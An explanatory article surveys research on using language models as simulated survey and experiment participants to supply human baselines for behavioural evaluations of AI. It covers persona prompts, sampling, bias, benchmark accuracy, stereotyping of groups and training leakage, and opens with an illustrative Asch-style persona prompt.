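> You are a 46-year-old woman from Ohio. You finished high school, work as a dental receptionist and consider yourself politically moderate. You are taking part in a study with seven other people. The group sees a line 10 cm long and three comparison lines: A is 8 cm, B is 10 cm and C is 12 cm. Everyone has to say which comparison line matches the first. The other seven people have all said C. Which line do you choose? Reply with one letter.

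If the model returns "B", the researcher records that this respondent did not conform. If 500 of 10,000 simulated respondents choose C, the simulated conformity rate is 5%, as in the invented example. A control condition leaves out the other people's answers to show how often respondents choose C without pressure. The model being tested receives the same items without the description of the woman from Ohio.

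Argyle and colleagues explain the second step, drawing personas from a known population, with a formula. If V is an answer and B a person's background, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Internet users, who wrote much of the training text, are not a representative sample of voters. Researchers can correct for this by taking P(B), the mix of backgrounds, from a national survey. The model then supplies only P(V | B), the answers of people with a given background.

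Better sampling of personas corrects the composition of the sample but not the model's answers for each group. Suppose a model produces conformity rates of 2% for younger personas and 8% for older ones. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 5%, and one with 80% younger personas gives 3.2%. No mix of the two groups can give more than 8%, so if real people conform in 37% of trials, better sampling will not fix the baseline.

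The wording of persona prompts varies between studies. Argyle and colleagues wrote in the first person ("I am a strong Republican"). Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, addressed the model directly ("You are a socialist"). Aher and colleagues described a named person in the third person and stopped just before that person's decision, which the model then supplied. They also refined their prompts before looking at any results, checking only how often the model gave a usable answer. Without this precaution, a researcher could keep rewording a prompt until the simulation produced the expected finding.

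### From a bare question to a model trained on experiments

Researchers can ask a model the same question repeatedly without giving it a persona, although repeated answers from one system are not a sample of a population. Adding demographic information does not always help. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), some set-ups predicted correlations in human data better than other human data did. The set-ups that did so most often generally used little or no demographic information.

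Aher and colleagues gave their simulated participants only a title and a surname, combining "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames from the US census to get 1,000 names. Even these small details affected the answers. In the ultimatum game, simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only about 20% of the time. Human experiments have not found consistent gender differences in this game, so variation between personas does not by itself show that a simulation is realistic.

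Demographic prompts list more traits. The template in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers gender, age, politics, religion, education, income and whether the person lives in a city. It then tells the model to respond as that person and not to hedge. Demographics let researchers match a population's make-up and compare groups. But two people with the same profile get the same prompt, so any difference between their simulated answers comes from randomness in the model's output.

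A written backstory can distinguish people who share a demographic profile. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 50 biographies to fit a study's target population, and software checks them for contradictions and near-duplicates. One describes a 63-year-old tatami craftsman in the Japanese city of Kurashiki who left school at 15. Hazra and colleagues use these respondents to find ambiguous survey questions, which does not require accurate answers. A human baseline does, and researchers cannot compare the invented craftsman's answers with a real person's because he has no real counterpart.

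Each interview-based agent simulates a specific real person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults, who each spent about two hours talking to an AI voice interviewer. The interviewer followed an existing script about people's life stories and views on society, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's transcript into a model's prompt and instruct the model to imitate them. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while an earlier analysis used GPT-4o.

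Park and colleagues identify two ways a transcript helps. Sometimes it already contains the answer to a survey question, given in reply to a different question. In other cases the model can infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews contain the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions from a major US social survey and provide a basis for inferring about four in ten. The researchers had already removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The interviews improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in economic games, which are closer to what a behavioural evaluation measures.

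A digital twin replaces the interview with a person's earlier answers to surveys and experiments. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 US adults 500 questions in three sessions. These covered demographics, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and classic experiments. In a fourth session, participants answered 88 of the questions again.

The researchers then divided each person's answers into three files. One contains the material for the persona prompt. Another holds the person's original answers to the 88 repeated questions, which the model has to predict without seeing. The last holds the answers from the fourth session, which show how consistently people answer the same question two to four weeks apart. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) prints part of a finished persona, which reproduces each question with its answer options and the participant's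 choice. Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen variations on the method, including short summaries of each person, and found that all had similar accuracy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that no set of answers fully captures a person.

These participants came from Prolific, so a baseline made from their digital twins represents, at best, Prolific workers with anything they had learned in earlier studies. The twins therefore do not solve the problem of experienced participants.

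Researchers can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. Binz and colleagues did this for Centaur, which they describe in *Centaur* (2024). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. The training minimised

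loss = −Σ log P(human response | preceding text),

where the sum covers only the participants' responses. The model therefore learned to predict what people chose and not how experimenters word their instructions. Binz and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size, which took about five days on one graphics processor.

Centaur is trained on people's recorded choices in experiments, whereas an ordinary language model is trained mostly on what people write. Park and colleagues went further and predicted participants' answers with a model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions. An evaluator who can do this already has human answers to the test items, so the simulation can at most extend an existing human baseline.

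### From single answers to a distribution

The most common way to obtain a response distribution is repeated sampling. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and a setting called temperature controls how the scores become probabilities:

P(answer i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the score of answer i and T the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its unadjusted probabilities. Close to 0, it nearly always picks the answer with the highest score. Horton and colleagues sampled at 1 when they asked simulated respondents whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They collected 100 answers for each of 24 combinations of political view and price. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

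Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same problem in a more direct test of GPT-4o. When they told the model to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 runs. They then gave it demographic personas and questions from US opinion surveys, and ran each combination 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, the answer never changed.

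Raising the temperature does not solve this. In some of the tests, the scores of the top two answers differed by more than 14 points. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes the leading answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the runner-up. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the provider's maximum is 2. Jang and colleagues link the problem to instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all three model families they compared, the instruction-tuned version was worse than the original at producing a requested distribution.

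Evaluators can avoid repeated sampling by reading the model's answer probabilities directly. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 1%, "B" 75% and "C" 4%, with the other 20% going to words that are not valid answers. Dividing C's 4% by the valid total of 80% gives it a share of 5%. Aher and colleagues point out that infinitely many runs would produce the same result. But this method removes only random error, and if the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the resulting distribution will be just as concentrated. Some providers do not disclose these probabilities. The method is also harder to use with models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning.

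Researchers can also ask the model what share of a population would choose each answer. Jang and colleagues compared this with simulating 100 personas per question. With the personas, an average of 46% of answers would have had to move to a different option to match the human distribution. When the model estimated the shares in a single run, the figure was 22%. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that also give the model the population's demographic make-up or ask for probabilities separately for each persona.

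A direct estimate of the shares contains no individual respondents, so researchers cannot use it to study how one person's answers to different questions relate. This matters little if the evaluator needs only a single conformity rate. For studies that need individuals, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between runs, which reduced the error by 21%.

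Some simulations produce free text, which researchers must convert into categories or ratings. In the Milgram simulation, the model wrote a sentence about what the participant did at each shock level. A second prompt asked whether the participant had given the shock, and the program used the answer to continue the scene. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the last shock, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's experiment. For a rating scale, the second prompt can ask which point best fits the text. Free text lets simulated respondents answer in their own words, but mistakes in the conversion add to any errors in the simulation.

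### Why 10,000 simulated answers are not 10,000 people

A very large simulated sample can look precise and still be wrong, because the expected error of a baseline has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + sampling variance / number of draws.

The bias is the difference between the true human rate and the rate the simulation would reach after infinitely many draws. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance of a single draw is p(1 − p). Averaging over more draws reduces the variance of the estimated rate but not the bias.

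The table applies this to the invented conformity rates of 37% for first-time participants and 5% for simulated respondents. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

| Baseline (invented rates) | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated answers | −32 | 2.2 | 32.1 |
| 10,000 simulated answers | −32 | 0.2 | 32.0 |
| 3 first-time participants | 0 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
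| 100 first-time participants | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Generating 100 times as many simulated answers reduces the typical error by less than 0.1 points. A sample of three randomly chosen first-time participants is far too small to use, but on average it would still come closer to the true rate than 10,000 simulated respondents.

In a random sample of people, one person's unusually high tendency to conform offsets another's unusually low one. But the personas all depend on the same simulating model, so if it underestimates how strongly people respond to a unanimous group, the error shifts every persona's answers in the same direction and does not average out. The standard error of the simulated answers measures only how much they differ from one another, so the evaluator needs human answers to estimate this bias.

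The standard error of 0.2 points is correct only if the 10,000 answers are independent. If a researcher runs each of 100 personas 100 times, and each persona repeats its own answer every time, the standard error is 2.2 points, the same as for 100 independent answers. Researchers should therefore report the number of different personas as well as the total number of answers.

### Claimed advantages

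Supporters of simulated respondents emphasise their low cost and speed. Horton and two colleagues report that they ran their experiments in minutes for a trivial amount of money. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which offers tools for such simulations. Agents built from data about real people cost more. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of tests and $30 for the second, and Toubia and colleagues paid each participant $37 for all four sessions. Park and colleagues recommend collecting such detailed data only when researchers expect to use the simulations for many purposes.

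*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes other claims in the literature, that simulated respondents allow longer questionnaires because they do not get tired, and that they might represent people who are hard or impossible to recruit, such as elites, small minorities or people from the past. Researchers also have the least human data on these groups to check the answers against.

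Evaluators concerned about experienced participants may be most interested in the claim that simulated respondents have no panel history. Each run can start from a fresh prompt, with no memory of earlier studies, although a digital twin may carry over the experience of the person it copies. The model's training data may also describe the experiment. Aher and colleagues consider this almost certain for the experiments they simulated.

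Researchers can also save the prompts and settings and rerun the study on the same model or a newer one. Horton and colleagues argue that any experimental method should be this easy to replicate. But people sometimes change their answers when asked a question again, so Chidichimo and colleagues warn that a perfectly consistent simulation can be a poor model of how people respond.

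## How closely simulated answers match human answers

A simulation can be right about one feature of human answers and wrong about another. For example, it might correctly show that people give in more often to a large majority than to a small one, yet put the share who give in at 5% when the real figure is 37%. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that researchers should test the features their use depends on and not combine them into a single score. In an evaluation of AI behaviour, which features matter depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make about the tested model.

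| Claim about the tested model | What the simulated baseline has to get right |
|---|---|
| The kinds of pressure that sway people most also sway the model most | The ranking of effects |
| Pressure changes the model's answers more than it changes people's | The size of effects |
| The model gives in more often than people do | The share of people who give in |
| The model always gives one answer where people disagree | The response distribution on each item |
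| The model acts more like older people than younger ones | The differences between groups |
| The model can predict what a particular person will do | That person's own answers |

### Ranking experimental effects

Simulated respondents have done best at predicting the effects of experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments that measured 469 effects in nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants in total. They used GPT-4 and demographic personas to simulate answers in each experimental condition, then calculated the effects as they would with human data.

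The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation also stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was probably not just repeating published results.

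Other researchers have found similar results by asking a model to forecast an experiment's results instead of simulating participants one by one. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. Forecasts from the older GPT-3.5 correlated at only 0.07, so success with one model is little evidence that another will forecast well.

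Simulations reproduce complicated effects less often than simple ones. *The AI interviewer* summarises a project in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The simulations reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Conformity research often studies interactions, such as whether a majority has more influence when it comes from the participant's own group.

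Accuracy also falls outside ordinary survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large projects that each test many treatments, covering 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower in this archive, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. The German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, describes these projects as studies with field experiments and calls the loss of accuracy substantial. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes separate research in which GPT-4 picked the correct outcome of published field experiments about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and studies from non-Western countries.

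A ranking of this quality could help an evaluator choose test items. If a team has 50 ideas for putting social pressure on a chatbot, it could use a simulation to pick the 10 that seem most likely to sway people, then test only those on human participants. AI stand-ins can also help rank people. Hullman and colleagues list a preregistered laboratory study in which people led teams of AI agents and, separately, teams of humans. The leaders' scores in the two settings correlated at 0.81.

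### Getting the size of effects right

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary on the Nature study. This kind of error doesn't lower a correlation, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose that majorities of two, four and seven people who give a wrong answer raise the share of wrong answers by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, while a simulation predicts 20, 40 and 60 points. The correlation between the predicted and real effects is exactly 1.

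The doubling can still reverse a conclusion about the tested model. If a majority of seven shifts the model's answers by 40 points, the model is more easily swayed than people, who shift by 30. But it looks less easily swayed when compared with the simulated respondents, who shift by 60.

Human forecasters in the study also overestimated the effects, according to taz. Bickley says that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. That is a good reason to consult a model when planning an experiment, where the alternative is an expert's guess. It is a less persuasive reason for using one as a human baseline, where the alternative is to measure what people do.

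Evidence from classic experiments suggests that simulation errors are too irregular to correct with a fixed rule, such as halving every predicted effect. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HumanStudy-Bench, a platform that recreates 12 published studies for language models. These include the disease problem, the trust game and an experiment by Asch on how people form impressions of others. The platform scores 45 hypotheses, all of which have some support from later human research. Liu and colleagues tested 10 models with four types of participant description, from none to a full backstory, and simulated 6,588 participants for each combination of model and description.

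They use two scores. The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers calculate the probability of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, first from the human data and then from the simulated data. The score is the probability that the two conclusions agree:

PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀,

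where h stands for the probabilities from the human data and a for those from the simulated data. If both sets of data make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely, the score is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91. If the simulated data make a negative effect 95% likely instead, the score is almost zero, even though both results may be statistically significant.

The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures whether the effects have the right size:

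ECS = ρ × C_b = 1 − MSE / V.

Here ρ is the correlation between human and simulated effect sizes, and C_b lowers the score if the simulated effects have the wrong average or spread. In the equivalent form, MSE is the mean squared difference between the two sets of effects, and V is the value expected if they were uncorrelated. An exact match scores 1, and uncorrelated effects score 0. The invented majorities, with perfect correlation and doubled effects, would score 0.36 in the unweighted version of this formula.

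Across the 40 combinations of model and description, the PAS ranged from 0.359 to 0.589. Even the best combination matched the human conclusion on only about 59% of tests, averaged over the 12 studies. The ECS ranged from −0.008 to 0.292, so every combination scored below the invented example. Halving the predictions would not fix these low scores, because the correlations were also low.

On individual tests, simulated answers tended to match human answers either very well or very badly. A quarter of tests had a PAS above 0.9, and 31% had one below 0.1. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size.

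In the disease problem, the models often preferred the certain option under both wordings, unlike people. Another study asked students how comfortable they and their peers were with drinking on campus. Human students rated their peers as more comfortable than themselves by 1.71 points, while the typical simulated gap was 0.63. Simulations overestimated effects more often than they underestimated them overall, but an evaluator who halved every simulated effect to correct for this would have moved this gap even further from the human result.

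These results look much less favourable than the correlation of 0.85, and the choice of experiments probably explains part of the difference. Ashokkumar and colleagues used survey experiments, in which people read something and answer questions about it. Liu and colleagues included economic games and judgement tasks, and success varied widely between them. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to act as a human participant, had a PAS of 0.62 on the social psychology studies and 0.26 on the games. The two studies also used different models. Several of the ten that Liu and colleagues tested are small, cheap versions, although one of these, GPT-5 Nano, had the highest scores. An evaluator who wants a baseline for trust or cooperation should therefore not rely on results from experiments about persuasive messages.

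*Bias Cascade* (2026) offers a possible reason why forecasts can succeed where simulations fail. In its experiments, simulations failed to produce outcomes that the same models predicted when asked directly. Adding the model's own prediction to the simulation did not significantly improve the result, but the wide confidence intervals do not rule out some improvement.

### Matching levels and distributions

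A simulation can predict an effect perfectly even when its answers are wrong in every condition. If T and C are the true human results with and without the treatment, and e_T and e_C are the simulation's errors, then

simulated effect = (T + e_T) − (C + e_C) = true effect + (e_T − e_C).

Simulated respondents can reproduce the size of an effect even when their answers are wrong, as long as the error is the same in both conditions. Suppose a change of wording reduces the share of people who choose a certain payment over a gamble from 70% to 40%, while the simulated share falls from 95% to 65%. The effect is 30 points in both cases, but the simulated respondents are 25 points too cautious under both wordings. An evaluator could use them to compare how strongly wording affects the tested model and people, but a comparison of how cautious the model and people are would be off by 25 points.

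Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, measured how well models predict the share of people who choose each answer. They combined 20 datasets covering moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries, and tested 45 models. Their measure of error is the total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to make two distributions identical. In its simplest form, the score is

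S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an even split between the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than an even split scores 0. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people really do split evenly.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, so their predictions were worse than assuming that people choose every option equally often.

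If people split 80% to 20% between two options, a simulation that predicts an even split is wrong by 30 points, and one that scores 40.8 is wrong by about 18 points. An error of 18 points is too large for a study that expects a gap of 5 or 10 points between people and the tested model. By the same simple formula, the invented simulated conformity rate of 5% would score about −146, because the true rate of 37% is 32 points from the simulated rate but only 13 points from an even split.

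The SimBench scores also don't cover simulations that run one persona at a time. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models directly for the percentage of people who would give each answer, which worked better than reading the models' answer probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that personas did worse than direct estimates, so an evaluator who runs personas separately should expect a worse match than the model's SimBench score suggests.

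The human data also has limits. One of the populations in SimBench is US workers on Mechanical Turk, many of whom are probably experienced participants.

Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, instruction-tuned versions consistently scored higher than untuned ones, but the gain came from questions on which most people agree. On questions that divide people, instruction tuning made the predictions worse. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of tuning. It makes models better at following the instruction to predict a population's answers, but it also concentrates their predictions on fewer options.

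Behavioural evaluations often use questions that divide people. If 37% of people give in to a majority and 63% resist, a model that concentrates its predictions on the more common answer will underestimate conformity. The model could make this error and still have a good average score on a benchmark with many near-unanimous questions.

Researchers disagree about whether newer models will solve the problem. Scores on SimBench rose steadily with model size and correlated at 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, so today's more capable models may well score higher. Jacy Reese Anthis, a researcher who supports the use of simulations, expected that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements, according to Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*.

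The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes an international study that found the opposite trend. The study used Psych-201, a collection of about 26 million responses from some 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. Assistant training made the models worse at modelling these responses, and the decline grew with each new model generation. Both findings can be true, since a model may get better at estimating percentages for a whole population while getting worse at imitating individual people's choices.

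On tests of knowledge, simulated answers can have large errors in level. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) discusses using simulated test-takers to estimate how difficult exam questions are for people. In one example, the difficulties ranged from −2 to 2, and the simulated estimates were typically off by 1.90. If the difficulties were spread evenly over that range, estimating 0 for every question would typically be off by only about 1.15. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were. An evaluator who simulated people taking the Cognitive Reflection Test might find the same bias, since the model can probably solve questions that most people get wrong.

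### Spread and differences between groups

A simulation with the right average can still make people look too similar. Chidichimo and colleagues, who work at the simulation company Artificial Societies, compared nine models with 20 sources of human data. The models often used only part of a rating scale and answered more consistently than people do when a question is repeated. In research on simulated test-takers, the answers of 18 openly available models also fell within a narrow band, even when the prompts described people of different abilities. In one comparison, GPT-4 was worse than the weaker GPT-3.5 at raising its accuracy when the prompt described a more able person.

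Too little variety in simulated answers matters when the evaluator wants to know whether the tested model's answers are unusually uniform. Taubenfeld and colleagues had real human answers, so they could show that models gave nearly unanimous advice on dilemmas that divided people. If they had used a simulated baseline that was just as unanimous, the models would have looked normal.

Critics of simulated respondents say that simulations flatten groups, and also that they stereotype people by making their answers depend too much on their group. These two complaints seem to contradict each other. On flattening, Hullman and colleagues list a study that compared model outputs with the answers of 3,200 people across 16 identities. Its title includes the claim that language models "can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups".

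Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, provide strong evidence that LLMs stereotype the people they simulate. They tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a demographic trait explains. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated the influence of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at least as strongly as the smallest.

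The two complaints are compatible, because total variation has two parts:

total variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages.

The share of the variation in answers that group membership explains is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. Suppose two equally large groups have average ratings of 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, which makes the variance between them 0.25. If the variance within each group is 4, membership explains 0.25 / 4.25, or about 6% of the variation. If a simulation gets both averages right but reduces the variance within each group to 0.25, membership explains 50%. The simulation then shows both flattening, because members of the same group answer too much alike, and stereotyping, because group membership predicts their answers too well.

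Chen and colleagues found that the models also exaggerated the gaps between group averages by a factor of two to four. When they used the simulated answers to choose which group a campaign should target, they picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. On the World Values Survey, the simulated answers showed a division between groups that did not exist among real people in up to 41% of cases. An evaluator who used simulated answers as a baseline to claim that a chatbot behaves more like conservatives than liberals could be comparing it with exaggerated versions of both groups.

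The evidence for using simulated respondents is more encouraging when researchers only need to know how groups rank relative to one another. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave four models the profiles of people who had taken part in a 2024 European survey about AI at work. Several models largely reproduced how age and education groups ranked in their general attitudes towards AI, and some captured differences between countries. The models did worse on opinions about specific uses of AI in the workplace, and some ranked groups correctly but gave average ratings that were far from the human ones. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call the results cautiously constructive, but stress that they come from a single survey on one subject.

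Accuracy can also vary by group. Bickley notes that GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups in the 70 US experiments, though some differences favoured white and Republican samples. In SimBench, the models were least accurate for groups that share a religion or ideology. If a simulated baseline is more accurate for some groups than for others, the tested model may appear to resemble one group more closely than another because of errors in the simulation.

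The relationships between a person's answers matter when evaluators combine several questions into one score. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. They measured how strongly answers to different questions were related, for example by calculating how much of the variation a single underlying dimension could explain. If everyone's answers followed entirely from their position between left and right, one dimension would explain all of it. They conclude that simulated respondents distort the structure of people's beliefs.

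This kind of distortion can give a combined score the wrong spread even if every question looks right on its own. For the average of k questions that each have a variance of 1 and correlate with each other at r,

variance of the average = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Suppose a risk-taking score is the average of 10 answers, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between answers is 0.2 in humans and 0.6 in the simulation. The variance of the score would be 0.28 in humans and 0.64 in the simulation. The simulated standard deviation would be about 50% larger, so a tested model with an extreme score might appear to fall within the normal human range. Chidichimo and colleagues cite a test of depression and anxiety questionnaires in which the simulated answers were highly consistent with each other but did not have the structure found in human answers.

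Supporters reply that most of these results come from general-purpose assistants, and that training on human data can help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. This improvement is considerable, but it is relative, so the remaining error depends on how poor the match was to begin with.

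### Predicting individual people

Interview-based agents are best known for their 85% result on the General Social Survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that participants in the project by Park and colleagues completed that survey, a personality questionnaire, five economic games and five experiments. The researchers then had the agents complete the same tasks and compared the answers.

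The 85% does not mean that the agents got 85% of the survey answers right. The researchers divided the agents' accuracy by the participants' own consistency over two weeks:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves.

For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that predicts 68% of them correctly scores 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because we can't expect a simulation to predict people better than they predict themselves, but it makes the agents' raw accuracy easy to overestimate.

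High accuracy for individuals also does not guarantee a good population baseline. In the invented conformity example, 63% of people resist the majority, so a simulation that predicts everyone will resist is correct for 63% of people. If people behave the same way in 80% of repeated trials, its normalised accuracy is 79%, yet it gives a conformity rate of 0% instead of 37%. Even when agents predict individuals well, an evaluator should separately check the simulated rate against human data.

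A model's accuracy is also hard to judge without a simpler method to compare it with. Chen and colleagues used a lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On the US questions, the best models tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, all four models were between 11 and 22 percentage points less accurate than the statistical baseline. The table needs human answers to the same question, which an evaluator with a new test will not have. A simulation could still be useful in that case, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that the models add information about a person beyond their demographics.

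Their finding applies to prompts that contain only demographics. Interviews and earlier survey answers give the model much more information, although Chidichimo and colleagues found that richer profiles improved predictions for some models and worsened them for others. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study that found that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

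Better predictions of individuals can even come with a worse distribution. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared the four language models with conventional statistical models trained on the survey's real answers. The statistical models predicted individuals best and got the averages nearly right, but their predictions varied much less than the real answers. This follows from the way such predictions work. If Y is a person's answer and X is what the researcher knows about them, then

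variance of Y = variance of the average answer given X + average variance of Y given X.

Predicting the average answer for people with the same recorded characteristics minimises squared error but leaves out the variation among those people. Some of the language models reproduced more of the real variation but made larger errors about individuals. For a population baseline, variation matters more than accuracy about individuals, provided the average is also right, because the evaluator needs to know how many people would give in to the majority rather than which ones.

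## Whether the simulating model already knows the experiment

Simulated respondents have not taken part in earlier studies, but the model simulating them may still know the experiment from its training data. Those data almost certainly describe the procedure, purpose and results of an experiment as famous as Asch's, so the model may know it better than anyone on a crowdsourcing panel does.

### Recall, acting out and general knowledge

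If a simulation of the Asch task gives a conformity rate of about a third, as in the original experiment, the model may have recalled the published figure. It may have recognised a conformity experiment and acted out the behaviour that participants in such experiments are known for. Or it may have relied on general knowledge of how people behave in groups, learned from descriptions of meetings, classrooms and families.

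An evaluator can't use the conformity rate on the Asch task alone to tell these explanations apart. The difference matters when the evaluator moves to a new test with no published human result, because the model then has no result to recall. If the model acts out familiar paradigms, its answers depend on whether it recognises the new test as a version of one, and on how strong it assumes the effect is. Only general knowledge of people gives a reason to expect accurate answers on the new test.

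A simulation that works by recalling published results adds little, even on old tests, because the evaluator could take the human result and its sample size directly from the original publication.

### The "no training leakage" condition

Training leakage is the presence of a study's materials or results in the simulating model's training data. Three economists, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain when it invalidates a test of accuracy. A researcher who checks a model's predictions against a dataset learns how well it predicts new cases if and only if that dataset does not overlap with the training data. In their notation, t_σ is 1 if the training data contain the text σ and 0 if they do not, and d_σ does the same for the researcher's dataset. No overlap then means

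t_σ × d_σ = 0 for every text σ.

The training data here include everything the model learned from, including the later stages that turn it into an assistant.

Suppose an evaluator checks a simulation against 20 published experiments, 16 of which were in the simulating model's training data. The simulated rates are off by an average of 3 percentage points for those 16 and 20 points for the other four. The average error over all 20 is 6.4 points, which looks acceptable for many purposes, but the evaluator should expect an error of about 20 points on a new test that the model hasn't seen.

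Hullman and colleagues explain that researchers usually want to use simulated respondents on a wider set of tests than the ones they checked them on. To meet the condition, the model should not have trained on any test in that wider set. For conformity research, that would require a model that has not trained on any conformity experiment, which probably rules out every general-purpose model.

Researchers often cannot check for leakage, because the companies that make the largest proprietary models typically disclose only a cut-off date for the training data. According to Hullman and colleagues, researchers must therefore train their own model, use one with open training data, or study only scenarios that appeared after the cut-off. Ludwig and colleagues suggest pairing a model with fixed, published weights with texts that appeared after its release.

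Hullman and colleagues also describe a way around the condition. The researcher lists every relevant version of a task, for example by varying the number of players and the amount of money in a cooperation game, and collects human answers for a random sample of those versions. The researcher uses part of the sample to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. Even if the model has memorised some versions, the random sample contains about the same share of them as the full list, so the accuracy estimate is fair, but only for versions on the list.

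Meeting the condition makes an accuracy check trustworthy, but the check may still show that the simulation is inaccurate. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated participants can supplement a small sample of human answers but not fully replace it.

### Naming the experiment changes the answers

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the most direct test of what a model does with its knowledge of famous experiments. Its benchmark, PsyAgentBench, contains 41,904 trials and varies two features of each experiment. The prompt either names the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity study, or presents it as a routine task. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as a conformity task in which the model matches strings of symbols instead of lines.

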